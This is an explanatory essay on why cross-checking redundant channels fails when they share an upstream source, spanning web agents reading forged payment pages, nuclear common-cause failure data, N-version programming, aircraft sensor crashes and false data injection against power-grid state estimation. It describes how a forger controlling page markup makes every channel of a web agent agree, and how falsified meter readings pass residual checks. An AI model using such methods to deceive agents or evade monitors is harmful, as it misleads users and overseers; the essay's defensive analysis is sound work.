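# Why cross-checking redundant input channels fails when they share an upstream source

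## What agreement between channels can and cannot show

Many systems receive information about the same thing through more than one channel. An airliner has several airspeed probes, a power grid has thousands of meters, and an AI model that operates a website may get both a picture of the page and a text description of it. Designers add channels partly so that a system can keep going when one breaks, and partly so that it can cross-check them, comparing their readings and relying more on those that match. Cross-checking works well when the channels fail independently. But when they all draw their content from one upstream source and the fault lies in that source, every channel carries the same error and cross-checking doesn't detect it. Reliability engineers call the failure of several redundant parts through one shared cause a common-cause failure.

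### Three readings of one button

A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. Suppose a user asks one to pay an electricity bill, and it reaches a page with a button marked "Pay City Electric". The agent reads the page through three channels: a vision model that looks at a screenshot, optical character recognition (OCR) that extracts the on-screen text from an image, and the browser's accessibility tree, a simplified text list of the page's elements that exists mainly for screen readers and other assistive software. All three give the same label. How much more confident should the agent be that pressing the button will pay the electricity company?

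*Tactile* (2026) describes a computer-use agent of roughly this design, one that operates a whole desktop and not only a browser. It reads accessibility data when a program exposes them, uses OCR when visible text is the best guide to a location, and uses the screen image when neither helps. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, can supply screenshots, the accessibility tree or both. Each entry in its tree includes the element's visible text and its rectangle on the screen, so an agent can find a button by either its entry or its position. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two channels complement each other because the screenshot gives visual context and the tree gives exact labels and element types. These reasons concern coverage, and whether a match between the channels also confirms anything depends on where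 the label came from.

The label starts on a server, which sends the browser a file of markup containing the page's text and structure. From the markup the browser builds the document object model (DOM), its internal tree of the page's elements. Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works* sets out what happens next in Google's browser. The browser combines the DOM with the page's style rules to make a layout tree, and then builds the accessibility tree from the DOM and the layout tree together. A second browser engine follows the same plan: according to Servo's *Generating accessibility trees for web content*, the accessibility code sits in the layout component because it needs data from both. The DOM and the style rules also determine most of what the browser paints on the screen. The screenshot copies those pixels, and OCR reads the copy. The whole dependency tree looks like this:

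- markup from the server
  - DOM
    - accessibility tree
    - rendered pixels
      - screenshot, as the vision model sees it
      - OCR text

All the channels derive from the same markup. The user cares about which account will receive the money, but no channel shows this directly. Each shows only what the server sent, after one or two steps of processing. Liu and colleagues, who build attacks on web agents to train the agents to resist them, rely on this property. One change to the DOM alters both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, so the two "always agree".

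The picture does have some inputs of its own. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* lists canvases (areas a script draws on directly) and external resources such as images, video and fonts alongside the DOM and the style rules. Someone who controls only one image on the page can therefore change the pixels without changing the tree's text, but someone who controls the whole page chooses all of these inputs.

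### Misreadings and false sources

A reader can misread the label, as when OCR takes one letter for another or the vision model skips a word. The label itself can also be false, in which case every reader may copy it perfectly. Either error can be accidental or deliberate. A faint font can cause a misreading by accident, and an attacker can doctor an image to cause one. Similarly, a false label can come from a developer who pastes the wrong company's name onto a button by mistake, or from a forger who copies City Electric's payment page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line for attacks on computer-use agents, between deceiving the model that looks at the screen and changing the information in the DOM.

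A cross-check is good at catching misreadings, because three different readers seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, but it cannot detect a false label that all three read correctly. In *Philosophical Investigations* (§265), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and tries to check his memory by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the picture cannot confirm the memory if nothing can test the picture itself. He compares this person to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was true". A second copy would expose a smudge or a missing page in the first, but it would not reveal that a story was false.

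The data-processing inequality, from information theory, is an exact version of this point. If three quantities form a chain, X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can carry no more information about X than Y does. Xie puts it plainly in lecture notes for a course at Duke University: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." In the example, X is the true recipient of the payment, Y is everything the server sent, and Z is the agent's three readings taken together. The readings cannot contain more information about the recipient than the server's material does. Adding more readers may help the agent determine precisely what the server sent, but it cannot raise that limit. The inequality no longer applies once one channel reaches X by a different path, such as a telephone call to the electricity company.

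The distinction between accident and design also matters because an engineer can try to estimate the rate of accidents from past failures, whereas an adversary chooses where to strike after learning what the defence is. If agents start to compare the screenshot with the accessibility tree, doctoring the screenshot alone is no longer worthwhile, and a sensible attacker alters the markup instead, since one change there affects both.

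### How much agreement is worth

Probability theory can put a figure on the loss. Take the claim that the page belongs to City Electric, and suppose that it is false. Let c be the chance that a false claim comes with control of the shared source. In that case every channel delivers the genuine-looking label. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, each channel has to go wrong by itself in order to support the claim, and e is the chance that it does. If the channels err independently, all n of them do so with probability eⁿ. Adding the two cases gives:

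P(all n channels agree | claim false) = c + (1 − c)eⁿ

More channels shrink eⁿ towards zero. They leave c where it was.

If genuine pages always produce agreement, then by Bayes' theorem n agreeing channels multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1/(c + (1 − c)eⁿ). The denominator is never less than c, so agreement can multiply the odds by at most 1/c, however many channels a designer adds.

Suppose that one page in ten is fake and that each channel errs one time in ten. If the channels are independent (c = 0), one supporting channel cuts the chance of a fake from 10% to 1.1%, and three cut it to 0.011%. If the forger controls the markup in half of all fakes (c = 0.5), one supporting channel cuts the chance to 5.8%, and three cut it to 5.3%. The table gives the chance of a fake for these and two intermediate cases.

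| c | One channel | Two channels | Three channels | Limit with ever more channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.22% | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

When c is 0.5, the third channel multiplies the odds by about 1.009, whereas an independent one would multiply them by 10. Any number of channels that share the markup can at most double the odds, so together they provide less evidence than one channel with a separate origin. Even when c is 0.01, channels that share the markup can multiply the odds by at most 100, which two independent channels would already achieve.

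These values of c are illustrative, and no single value may hold for long against an adversary. If attackers respond to the cross-check by targeting the markup, c rises towards 1, the ceiling falls towards 1, and agreement eventually provides no evidence. The term eⁿ is probably too low, because OCR and the vision model process the same pixels. Faint text can defeat both at once, so the chance that both err lies somewhere between e² and e.

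More agreement can lower confidence if genuine pages do not always produce agreement. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show this for a police line-up in *Too good to be true* (2016). Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out the real culprit 52% of the time and an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups have a bias that leads 90% of witnesses to the suspect, guilty or innocent. If the odds of guilt start out even, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses this fallible should sometimes disagree, so a long run of identical answers suggests that the line-up is biased. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which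 the Sanhedrin, the high court, acquitted a defendant whom its judges condemned unanimously.

A web agent would face this effect if genuine pages were less consistent than forged ones. Suppose that each channel reads a genuine page correctly nine times in ten, while a forger makes everything on a controlled page match. With c = 0.5 and the other figures as before, the chance that a page is fake after unanimous readings rises with the number of channels, from 6.4% for one to 7.1% for three. If controlled pages are as inconsistent as genuine ones, this chance no longer rises and the ceiling of 1/c applies again.

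### What makes witnesses independent

All of this depends on what "independent" means. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry in which one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, which seems to make them more credible. Bovens and Hartmann describe two discoveries that would undermine this. The sources may have conferred beforehand, or all three may have seen only the jacket, with two of them inferring the knife and the affair from it. They define independent sources as those that gather information only by observing the facts they report on. In probabilistic terms, once we know whether a fact is true, the chance that its source will report it doesn't depend on any other fact or any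 other source's report.

The agent's three channels fail this test when the question is who gets the money, like the witnesses who all saw the same jacket. They come much closer to passing when the question is what the server's markup contains, because each channel observes the markup more or less directly. The three readings can therefore be good evidence of the page's wording but poor evidence that the page is accurate.

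*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) separates three ways in which reports can come to match: the sources share evidence, they share a background such as the same training, or one has passed information to the other. In the paper's opening example, two friends both predict a thunderstorm, possibly because they heard the same radio forecast. All three arrangements can produce the same pattern of matching reports, so a high rate of agreement does not reveal which of them is present. In the experiments the paper reviews, lay people overlooked the redundancy in shared evidence, though they seemed to judge shared backgrounds more accurately. An agent's channels can have more than one of these dependencies. The screenshot and the accessibility tree share evidence, and two vision models trained on similar data share a background.

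Bovens and Hartmann make a serious counterargument in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). They show that two positive reports from a single instrument can support a hypothesis more strongly than one positive report from each of two independent instruments. In their model, each instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a random device. Let r be the chance that an instrument is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report anyway. The single instrument gives stronger support whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. A random device would probably not have repeated its positive report, so the repetition raises confidence in the instrument and therefore in the hypothesis.

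Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replied that unreliable sources in science rarely randomise. A researcher who runs the same correlation twice on the same data will get the same number twice, whether or not it bears on the hypothesis. This is systematic bias, and Claveau shows that under it two fully independent sources do confirm more than two that are either both reliable or both unreliable. In Claveau's simplified version of the model, with even prior odds and both r and a set at 0.2, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from an independent instrument, and to 88% if it comes from the same randomising instrument. If the instrument, when unreliable, repeats itself instead of randomising, a second report from it leaves the figure at 69%.

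A forged page is a biased source because it shows the same false label at every reading, so the exception that Bovens and Hartmann found does not apply to it. The exception may apply to the tools that read the page, though. If OCR returns the same text from several differently scaled screenshots, that is some reason to think its output is not random. Claveau adds that when sources are partly independent, a little more independence does not always strengthen confirmation.

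### What a cross-check does catch

Comparing two channels can expose faults that arise after their paths divide. Claveau's example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory but had its own detector. It could therefore expose a defect in OPERA's detector, but a fault in the beam would have affected both experiments. The official explanation turned out to be a defect in OPERA's detector.

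On a web page, the paths to the screenshot and the accessibility tree split inside the browser, so comparing the two can reveal errors introduced after that point. These include ordinary misreadings. If OCR mistakes a digit in an account number, the tree still has the digit as text. The comparison can also reveal tampering with one channel alone, such as an altered image that changes what the vision model sees but not the tree. Comparing the screenshot with the OCR text covers much less, because their paths split only after the browser has painted the pixels.

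Hidden text is the other main thing that comparing channels can catch. Chromium's documentation describes several ways in which the DOM, the accessibility tree and the screen can legitimately differ. Style rules can keep part of the DOM off the screen, a page can leave visible content out of the accessibility tree, and a developer can give an image button a text label that sighted users never see. An agent that compares its channels can notice these differences, and a forger who wants to address the agent without alerting the user may well need one.

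Pages that nobody has tampered with also contain these gaps. Developers deliberately leave decorative elements out of the accessibility tree, and browsers add entries that are not in the DOM, such as the numbers in a list. *Tactile* mentions custom canvases, remote desktops and image-only controls as places where an agent may have to rely on OCR or the picture, with little in the tree to compare them with. A strict cross-check will therefore stop the agent on many genuine pages, and loosening it to let those pages through will also let through some tampering.

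## Redundant machines, software and aircraft sensors that failed together, 1950s to 2024

Engineers were comparing redundant channels decades before web agents existed. They first assumed that the channels would fail independently, and learned how wrong this was from nuclear plant maintenance records, an experiment with 27 computer programs, and aircraft that crashed while their instruments agreed.

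### Majority voting

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and passing on whatever most of them output. In 1962 R. E. Lyons and W. Vanderkulk of IBM analysed the version that became standard, triple modular redundancy. Three copies do the same job, and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them share. The computer that steered NASA's Saturn V moon rocket had its logic circuits in triplicate for reliability.

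Suppose that each copy fails with probability p and that the copies fail independently. The vote goes wrong if all three fail, which has probability p³, or if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

P(vote fails) = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy's probability of failure, p, is 0.01, the voted system's is about 0.0003, so it fails once in 3,400 tries instead of once in 100. Voting helps only when p is below 0.5. At 0.5 the vote is no better than a single copy, and above that it is worse.

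Some redundant systems don't need voting. A cooling system with three pumps may need only one of them, and a stopped pump is easy to identify because it delivers no water. A faulty sensor is harder to identify because it can keep delivering a plausible number. Voting works as long as the faults are unrelated, but a shared fault can push two sensors to the same wrong number, which makes the healthy third sensor look faulty.

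### The beta factor

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so a plant has several emergency pumps and several diesel generators to power them. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives very small numbers. The Reactor Safety Study, a large assessment of accident risk at American reactors issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in October 1975, did not rely on that multiplication. It called common-cause failures "common-mode failures" and defined "cause" broadly enough to include a shared property, process, environment or outside event, according to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018). A month later, *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (Apostolakis, 1975) examined how such failures affect the reliability of redundant systems.

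The analysts had little data on joint failures, so in selected cases they used what the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) calls the "square root method". If two parts each fail with probability p, both fail with probability p² when they are independent and with probability p when they always fail together. The method takes the geometric mean of these two limits, without any measurement of how often the parts fail together. For p = 0.001, the limits are one in a million and one in a thousand, and the mean is about one in 32,000.

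Karl Fleming's beta factor, which he and his colleagues applied in a 1976 study of gas-cooled reactors, is something that engineers can estimate from records. It is the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the rest of its group. The second volume of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures* (1989) sets out the model. If a component's total failure probability is p, it fails alone with probability (1 − β)p, and the whole group fails at once with probability βp. For a group of n components, this gives approximately:

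P(all n fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The formula has the same form as the one for agreeing channels in the previous section, with β in place of c. The table gives the results for p = 0.001 and β = 0.1.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

If each channel fails once in 1,000 tries (p = 0.001) and a tenth of those failures hit every channel at once (β = 0.1), adding a second channel makes the system about ten times safer. It would be a thousand times safer if the channels were independent. A third channel reduces the remaining failures by only about 1%. With p = 0.01 and the same β, a two-out-of-three vote fails about once in 800 tries, four times as often as the formula for independent channels gives.

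### What the failure records show

A shared failure needs a root cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever brings the cause to several components. In an example from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1988 procedures, humidity can disable two components if they are in the same room. The procedures also describe a real case in which a plant's redundant safety injection system failed to start. A designer had specified motors that were too small for the valves in the redundant pump lines, so the valves could not open against the pressure that the running pumps created. Routine tests had not revealed the problem before the system was needed.

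Engineers can sometimes break the coupling without removing the cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 volume gives the hypothetical example of a plant that services three pumps a month apart and runs a functional test on each pump one month after its service. If a mechanic makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably expose it before anyone repeats it on the third.

The 1988 procedures summarise 2,654 actual or potential failures at American reactors from 1972 to 1981, of which 113, or about 4%, had a common cause. The share was 3% for diesel generators (22 of 674 events) but 15% for the breakers that shut the reactor down (11 of 72).

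Figures like these depend on how people read the reports. In an exercise from 1984 to 1985, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system at the Grohnde plant in West Germany. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the larger uncertainties came from deciding which failures to consider and how to interpret the data. Once the teams had settled those questions, the choice among the established formulas mattered little.

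The beta-factor model has a simplification that matters for the value of a third channel: every shared cause disables the entire group. Alpha factors allow for partial failures. In a group of m redundant components, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define it, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail:

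αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events that disabled k components. American plants use estimates from a national database. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists the values below. The travelling screens in the last row are moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water.

| Components and period | Both of two fail | All three of three fail |
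|---|---|---|
| All types, 1991–2005 | 4.1% of failure events | 0.9% |
| All types, 1997–2015 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Motor-driven pumps failing to start, 2006–2020 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Travelling screens blocked in extreme conditions, 2006–2020 | 15% | 6% |

An event that disables both of two components counts as one event but two component failures, so an α₂ of 2% corresponds to a β of about 4%. With the general figures for 1997–2015 and p = 0.001, two channels fail together about once in 24,000 tries and three about once in 73,000, so the third channel makes complete failure about three times rarer. This improvement is much larger than the 1% gain in the beta-factor example but much smaller than the thousandfold gain an independent channel would bring.

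Of the equipment in these records, the screens come closest to channels with one upstream source. They all filter water from the same river, lake or sea, so debris from a storm reaches every screen, and adding another at the same intake does little to help. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted failures by cause. In a pair of pumps, a failure to start has a 1.1% chance of disabling both overall, but a 3.5% chance when the cause is environmental. Their general starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the average, while those for faults inside a component are about half the average.

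These percentages rest on few events. The pump estimate combines four common-cause failures and about 340 independent ones with general figures for all component types. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) bases those general figures on 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures. Only 56 of the 268 were complete failures of a group. Many of the events occurred in groups of other sizes, so the analysts had to estimate how a failure in a pair, for instance, would have affected a group of three. They add that deciding what counts as a common-cause event still takes engineering judgement.

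The data are also getting scarcer. Ma and Kvarfordt counted 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020. The drop in events is good for the plants, but it makes the remaining risk harder to estimate.

When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses how serious a plant's lapse was, it doesn't accept a successful test of one redundant machine as proof that the other's breakdown was a one-off. If a poor maintenance procedure caused the breakdown, the same procedure applied to the second machine, which might have failed too despite passing one test. Plant operators have often disputed this policy, and the Commission concedes that its methods can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it. The reasoning is still sound, because a successful test shows that the second machine works now but is only weak evidence about whether the two machines share a cause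 of failure.

### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

Spare copies of a program don't protect against its bugs the way spare pumps protect against wear, because the same input triggers the same bug in every copy. In 1977 Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write programs from the same specification without contacting one another, and a voter compares the outputs. They hoped that separate teams would rarely make identical mistakes.

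John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published the best-known test of this idea in 1986. Students at both universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program's output differed from that of a separate reference program.

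Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs failed independently, almost no input would make eight of the 27 fail, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. By their counts, when one randomly chosen program fails on an input, a second also fails 1.9% of the time, about 27 times the average failure rate. The 1.9% can be compared with the nuclear figures.

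Voting still helped, making a trio 19 times more reliable than a typical single program. Across all possible trios of the 27 programs, at least two of the three failed on an average of 0.0037% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, a trio's failure rate would have been 3p² − 2p³, where p is the failure rate of a single program, and a trio would have been about 480 times more reliable.

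Some programs failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. Several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer after rounding. After a closer study of the faults, Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in 1990 that in other cases logically unrelated mistakes had caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

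The experiment was sharply criticized, especially by Avižienis and his colleagues. They objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed the disciplined process that N-version programming requires, which includes a carefully checked specification and more thorough testing of each version. In their view, a small exercise by students was weak evidence of how the method works when professionals apply it properly. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had set out to test one assumption, that the versions fail independently, and had never concluded that N-version programming was useless. They also pointed out that the UCLA group's own experiments had relied on student programmers.

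The criticism weakens any attempt to apply the figure of 19 to industry. A stricter process would probably have removed some of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found, perhaps including the shared ones. It gives much less support to the assumption that versions fail independently, because improving each program doesn't by itself make the remaining failures unrelated. In a larger study, which David Eckhardt of NASA and several colleagues published in 1991, sixty programmers at four universities developed and checked 20 versions of a program for managing redundant motion sensors on an aircraft. These versions also failed together more often than independence predicts.

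The experiment had another limit that better programming on either side could not remove, because all 27 programs and the reference program used to check them came from one specification. If that specification had contained an error, every program could have reproduced it, and the experiment would have recorded all 27 answers as correct.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on x. The average of θ over the inputs a program meets in use is the failure rate of a typical program, p = E[θ].

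Now choose two programs independently and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of this square over all inputs. By the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and therefore:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The term p² is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance adds to this whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even perfectly isolated teams will then produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

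Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on 5% of the hard inputs and none of the rest. The average failure rate p is 0.0005, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in four million inputs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.05², or once in 40,000. When the formula is applied to Knight and Leveson's counts, the variance accounts for about 96% of the joint failures between pairs of programs and p² for the other 4%.

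Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that the outlook improves if the teams have to work in different ways, an approach called forced diversity. One team might have to use a different algorithm or programming language from the other. Inputs that are hard for method A need not be hard for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function. The chance of a joint failure becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

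Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs written by different methods can fail together less often than independent programs would. In the example above, suppose that method B also has trouble with 1% of inputs, but a different 1%. The two programs then never fail together. Even when the covariance is not negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two unmixed pairs, one from each method. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])/2.

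An engineer can't tell from the formula which methods have different weaknesses. Using two programming languages may change the typing errors people make without making the difficult geometry any easier. If one method is much better than the other, two versions built with it can also be safer than one of each. Forced diversity is most convincing when there is a physical or logical reason to expect one method to work well where the other has trouble, and a test confirms it. Even then, if both methods start from the same specification, any errors in that specification remain.

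### Aeroperú 603: the controller's altitude came from the aircraft

Aeroperú Flight 603, a Boeing 757, took off from Lima shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996. Ground staff had taped over static ports on its left side while cleaning the aircraft, and nobody had removed the tape. Static ports are small holes in the fuselage through which instruments sense the pressure of the surrounding air. The altimeter converts this pressure into a height, and the airspeed indicator compares it with the pressure in a forward-facing tube. A false static pressure therefore corrupts both readings, even though they seem independent.

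The crew soon had readings that made no sense, and warnings both that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. They were over the sea at night and had no view of the ground to check against. They asked the air traffic controller for their altitude, which the controller read from the radar display. Late in the flight, the controller reported 9,700 feet, which matched the reading in the cockpit, but the aircraft was close to the water. It struck the Pacific, and all 70 people on board died.

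The controller's altitude figure came from the aircraft's own instruments. Air traffic radar of this kind sends a signal to a transponder on the aircraft, which replies with the altitude that the onboard air data system has calculated from static pressure. The radar measures the aircraft's position over the ground and can work out ground speed from successive positions, but it takes the altitude from the reply. The match between the cockpit and control room displays was therefore not independent evidence of the altitude, because both figures came from the taped static ports.

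The mistake was easy to make because the controller was a different person in a different place with different equipment, which usually suggests an independent source. Only someone who knew how the transponder gets its altitude would see that the two readings had the same origin.

The aircraft's radio altimeter was a channel with a separate origin, since it measured height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. The ground proximity system used that measurement and repeatedly and correctly warned the crew that they were too low. But the warnings came amid a string of false alarms and contradicted the matching altitudes from the cockpit altimeter and the controller. A majority vote among the three sources would have rejected the radio altimeter, which was correct.

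### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

The angle-of-attack sensors on XL Airways Germany Flight 888T were physically separate, but the same water got into two of them. These sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which it meets the wing. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft, an Airbus A320 that XL Airways was about to return to its owner, Air New Zealand, made a test flight from Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed it with high-pressure water without protecting the sensors, according to the 2010 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA.

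The A320 has three such sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at cruising altitude, fixing both vanes in place. Because both were measuring the same steady airflow when they froze, they stuck at nearly the same angle. Their readings were plausible and continued to agree for the rest of the flight.

The crew then tested the aircraft's low-speed protection, which is meant to keep the angle of attack from getting dangerously large. They slowed down at about 3,000 feet, far too low for such a test to be safe. As the true angle of attack rose, the third sensor's reading rose with it, but the other two stayed frozen and the protection did not activate. With two sensors frozen, flight-control logic that selects the middle of three readings must select a frozen one, and logic that discards the outlier discards the reading from the working sensor.

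The good sensor still triggered a stall warning, which the two frozen sensors could not have done at the angles where they had stuck. The crew applied full power, but the aircraft's tail had been trimmed to raise the nose during the slowdown, and the automatic trim had stopped working when the flight controls switched to a more basic mode. The nose rose too far, the crew lost control, and all seven people on board died. The frozen sensors explain why the protection failed but only partly explain the crash. The BEA also gives weight to the crew's decisions, above all the choice to make the test at such a low height without the required preparation.

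A second case suggests that the problem was not limited to one test flight. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze as it climbed away from Bilbao. Their false readings triggered the protection when it wasn't needed, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. European regulators issued an emergency directive about blocked sensors the following month. On the test flight the protection had failed to act, but in both cases the flight-control computers followed two sensors that had frozen together.

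A comparison with a different kind of measurement could have exposed the frozen pair. In still air, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle at which the aircraft is climbing. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can supply both, and ice in a vane doesn't affect them. On the Perpignan flight, the nose rose steadily but the climb angle did not increase to match, so the angle of attack had to be increasing, whatever the two vanes indicated. Such a comparison is forced diversity in Littlewood and Miller's sense, and it should work because the conditions that freeze a vane are not the ones that disturb a gyroscope.

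### Gazpromavia 9608: faulty sensors after maintenance

On 12 July 2024 a Sukhoi Superjet 100 of the Russian airline Gazpromavia crashed near Kolomna, south-east of Moscow, minutes after taking off from Lukhovitsy. It was flying to Moscow's Vnukovo airport after maintenance, with no passengers, and its three crew members died. Published accounts of the investigation attribute the crash to angle-of-attack sensors that maintenance staff had installed incorrectly. The sensors gave readings that were too high, so the flight-control system pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

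By that account, the faulty sensors shared a cause, the maintenance work. Reliability engineers would call this a human coupling, because the same people follow the same procedure on each sensor and can repeat the same error. The vanes themselves may have had no defects and turned freely with the airflow. But if the staff mounted them all at a similar wrong angle, the readings would be wrong by a similar amount, and comparing them would reveal little.

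There is less evidence here than for Perpignan, where the BEA could establish when each vane stopped moving. The link to maintenance is much better supported than any detailed account of how the Superjet's computers compared one sensor with another. Engineers can check for an installation error before take-off by setting each vane to a known angle with a separate gauge and seeing whether the system reports that angle. This tests each sensor against a reference that the maintenance team did not install.

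## Falsified measurements that pass every consistency test, 2009 to the present

The water in the A320's vanes and the tape over the 757's static ports produced matching readings by chance. But an attacker who knows which comparisons a monitoring system makes can work out beforehand which false readings will pass. Electricity grids are the best-studied case, because control centres check their meters with a short piece of algebra, and researchers can prove which falsifications it misses.

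### How a control centre checks its meters

Control centres estimate the condition of a power grid from its meter readings, a calculation called state estimation. The unknowns are the voltages at the grid's buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In a common simplification, the DC model, each unknown is a voltage angle, which is the timing of the alternating voltage at one bus relative to a reference bus. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Meters record these line flows and the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus.

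Let z be the list of readings, x the list of angles and e the meters' errors. A matrix H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, gives the effect of each angle on each reading:

z = Hx + e

The m readings normally far outnumber the n unknown angles. The estimator uses least squares to find the state x̂ that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the actual readings, z, and the predicted readings, Hx̂, giving accurate meters more weight. The gaps, z − Hx̂, are the residual. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Engineers set the threshold from the meters' normal errors, so they know how often to expect a false alarm.

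Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. H is then a column of three ones, and the least-squares estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual of each meter | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 15 | 11.7 | −1.7, −1.7, +3.3 | 4.1 |
| 10, 15, 15 | 13.3 | −3.3, +1.7, +1.7 | 4.1 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

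If one reading is false, the alarm goes off and the largest residual is at the faulty meter. If two are false, the alarm still goes off, but the largest residual is at the only correct meter, so an operator might discard the correct reading. If three are false, there is no residual and the alarm does not go off.

Power engineers knew about readings like those in the middle row, which they called "interacting bad measurements". By the 1980s they had developed ways to search for whole groups of faulty meters. These methods also depend on a large residual, so they don't help with readings like those in the last row.

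### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can do the same thing to an entire grid. Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings, and suppose that a = Hc, where c is any list of changes to the angles. Least squares then moves the estimate by exactly c, from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is:

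(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, which leaves the original residual. If the original readings raised no alarm, the falsified ones won't either. In the three-meter example c is 5, so slightly noisy readings of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 become 14.9, 15.0 and 15.1, and the pattern of small errors is unchanged.

The falsified readings are exactly what working meters would show if the angles really had changed by c. A small residual is evidence only that the readings fit some possible state of the grid, not that the grid is in that state.

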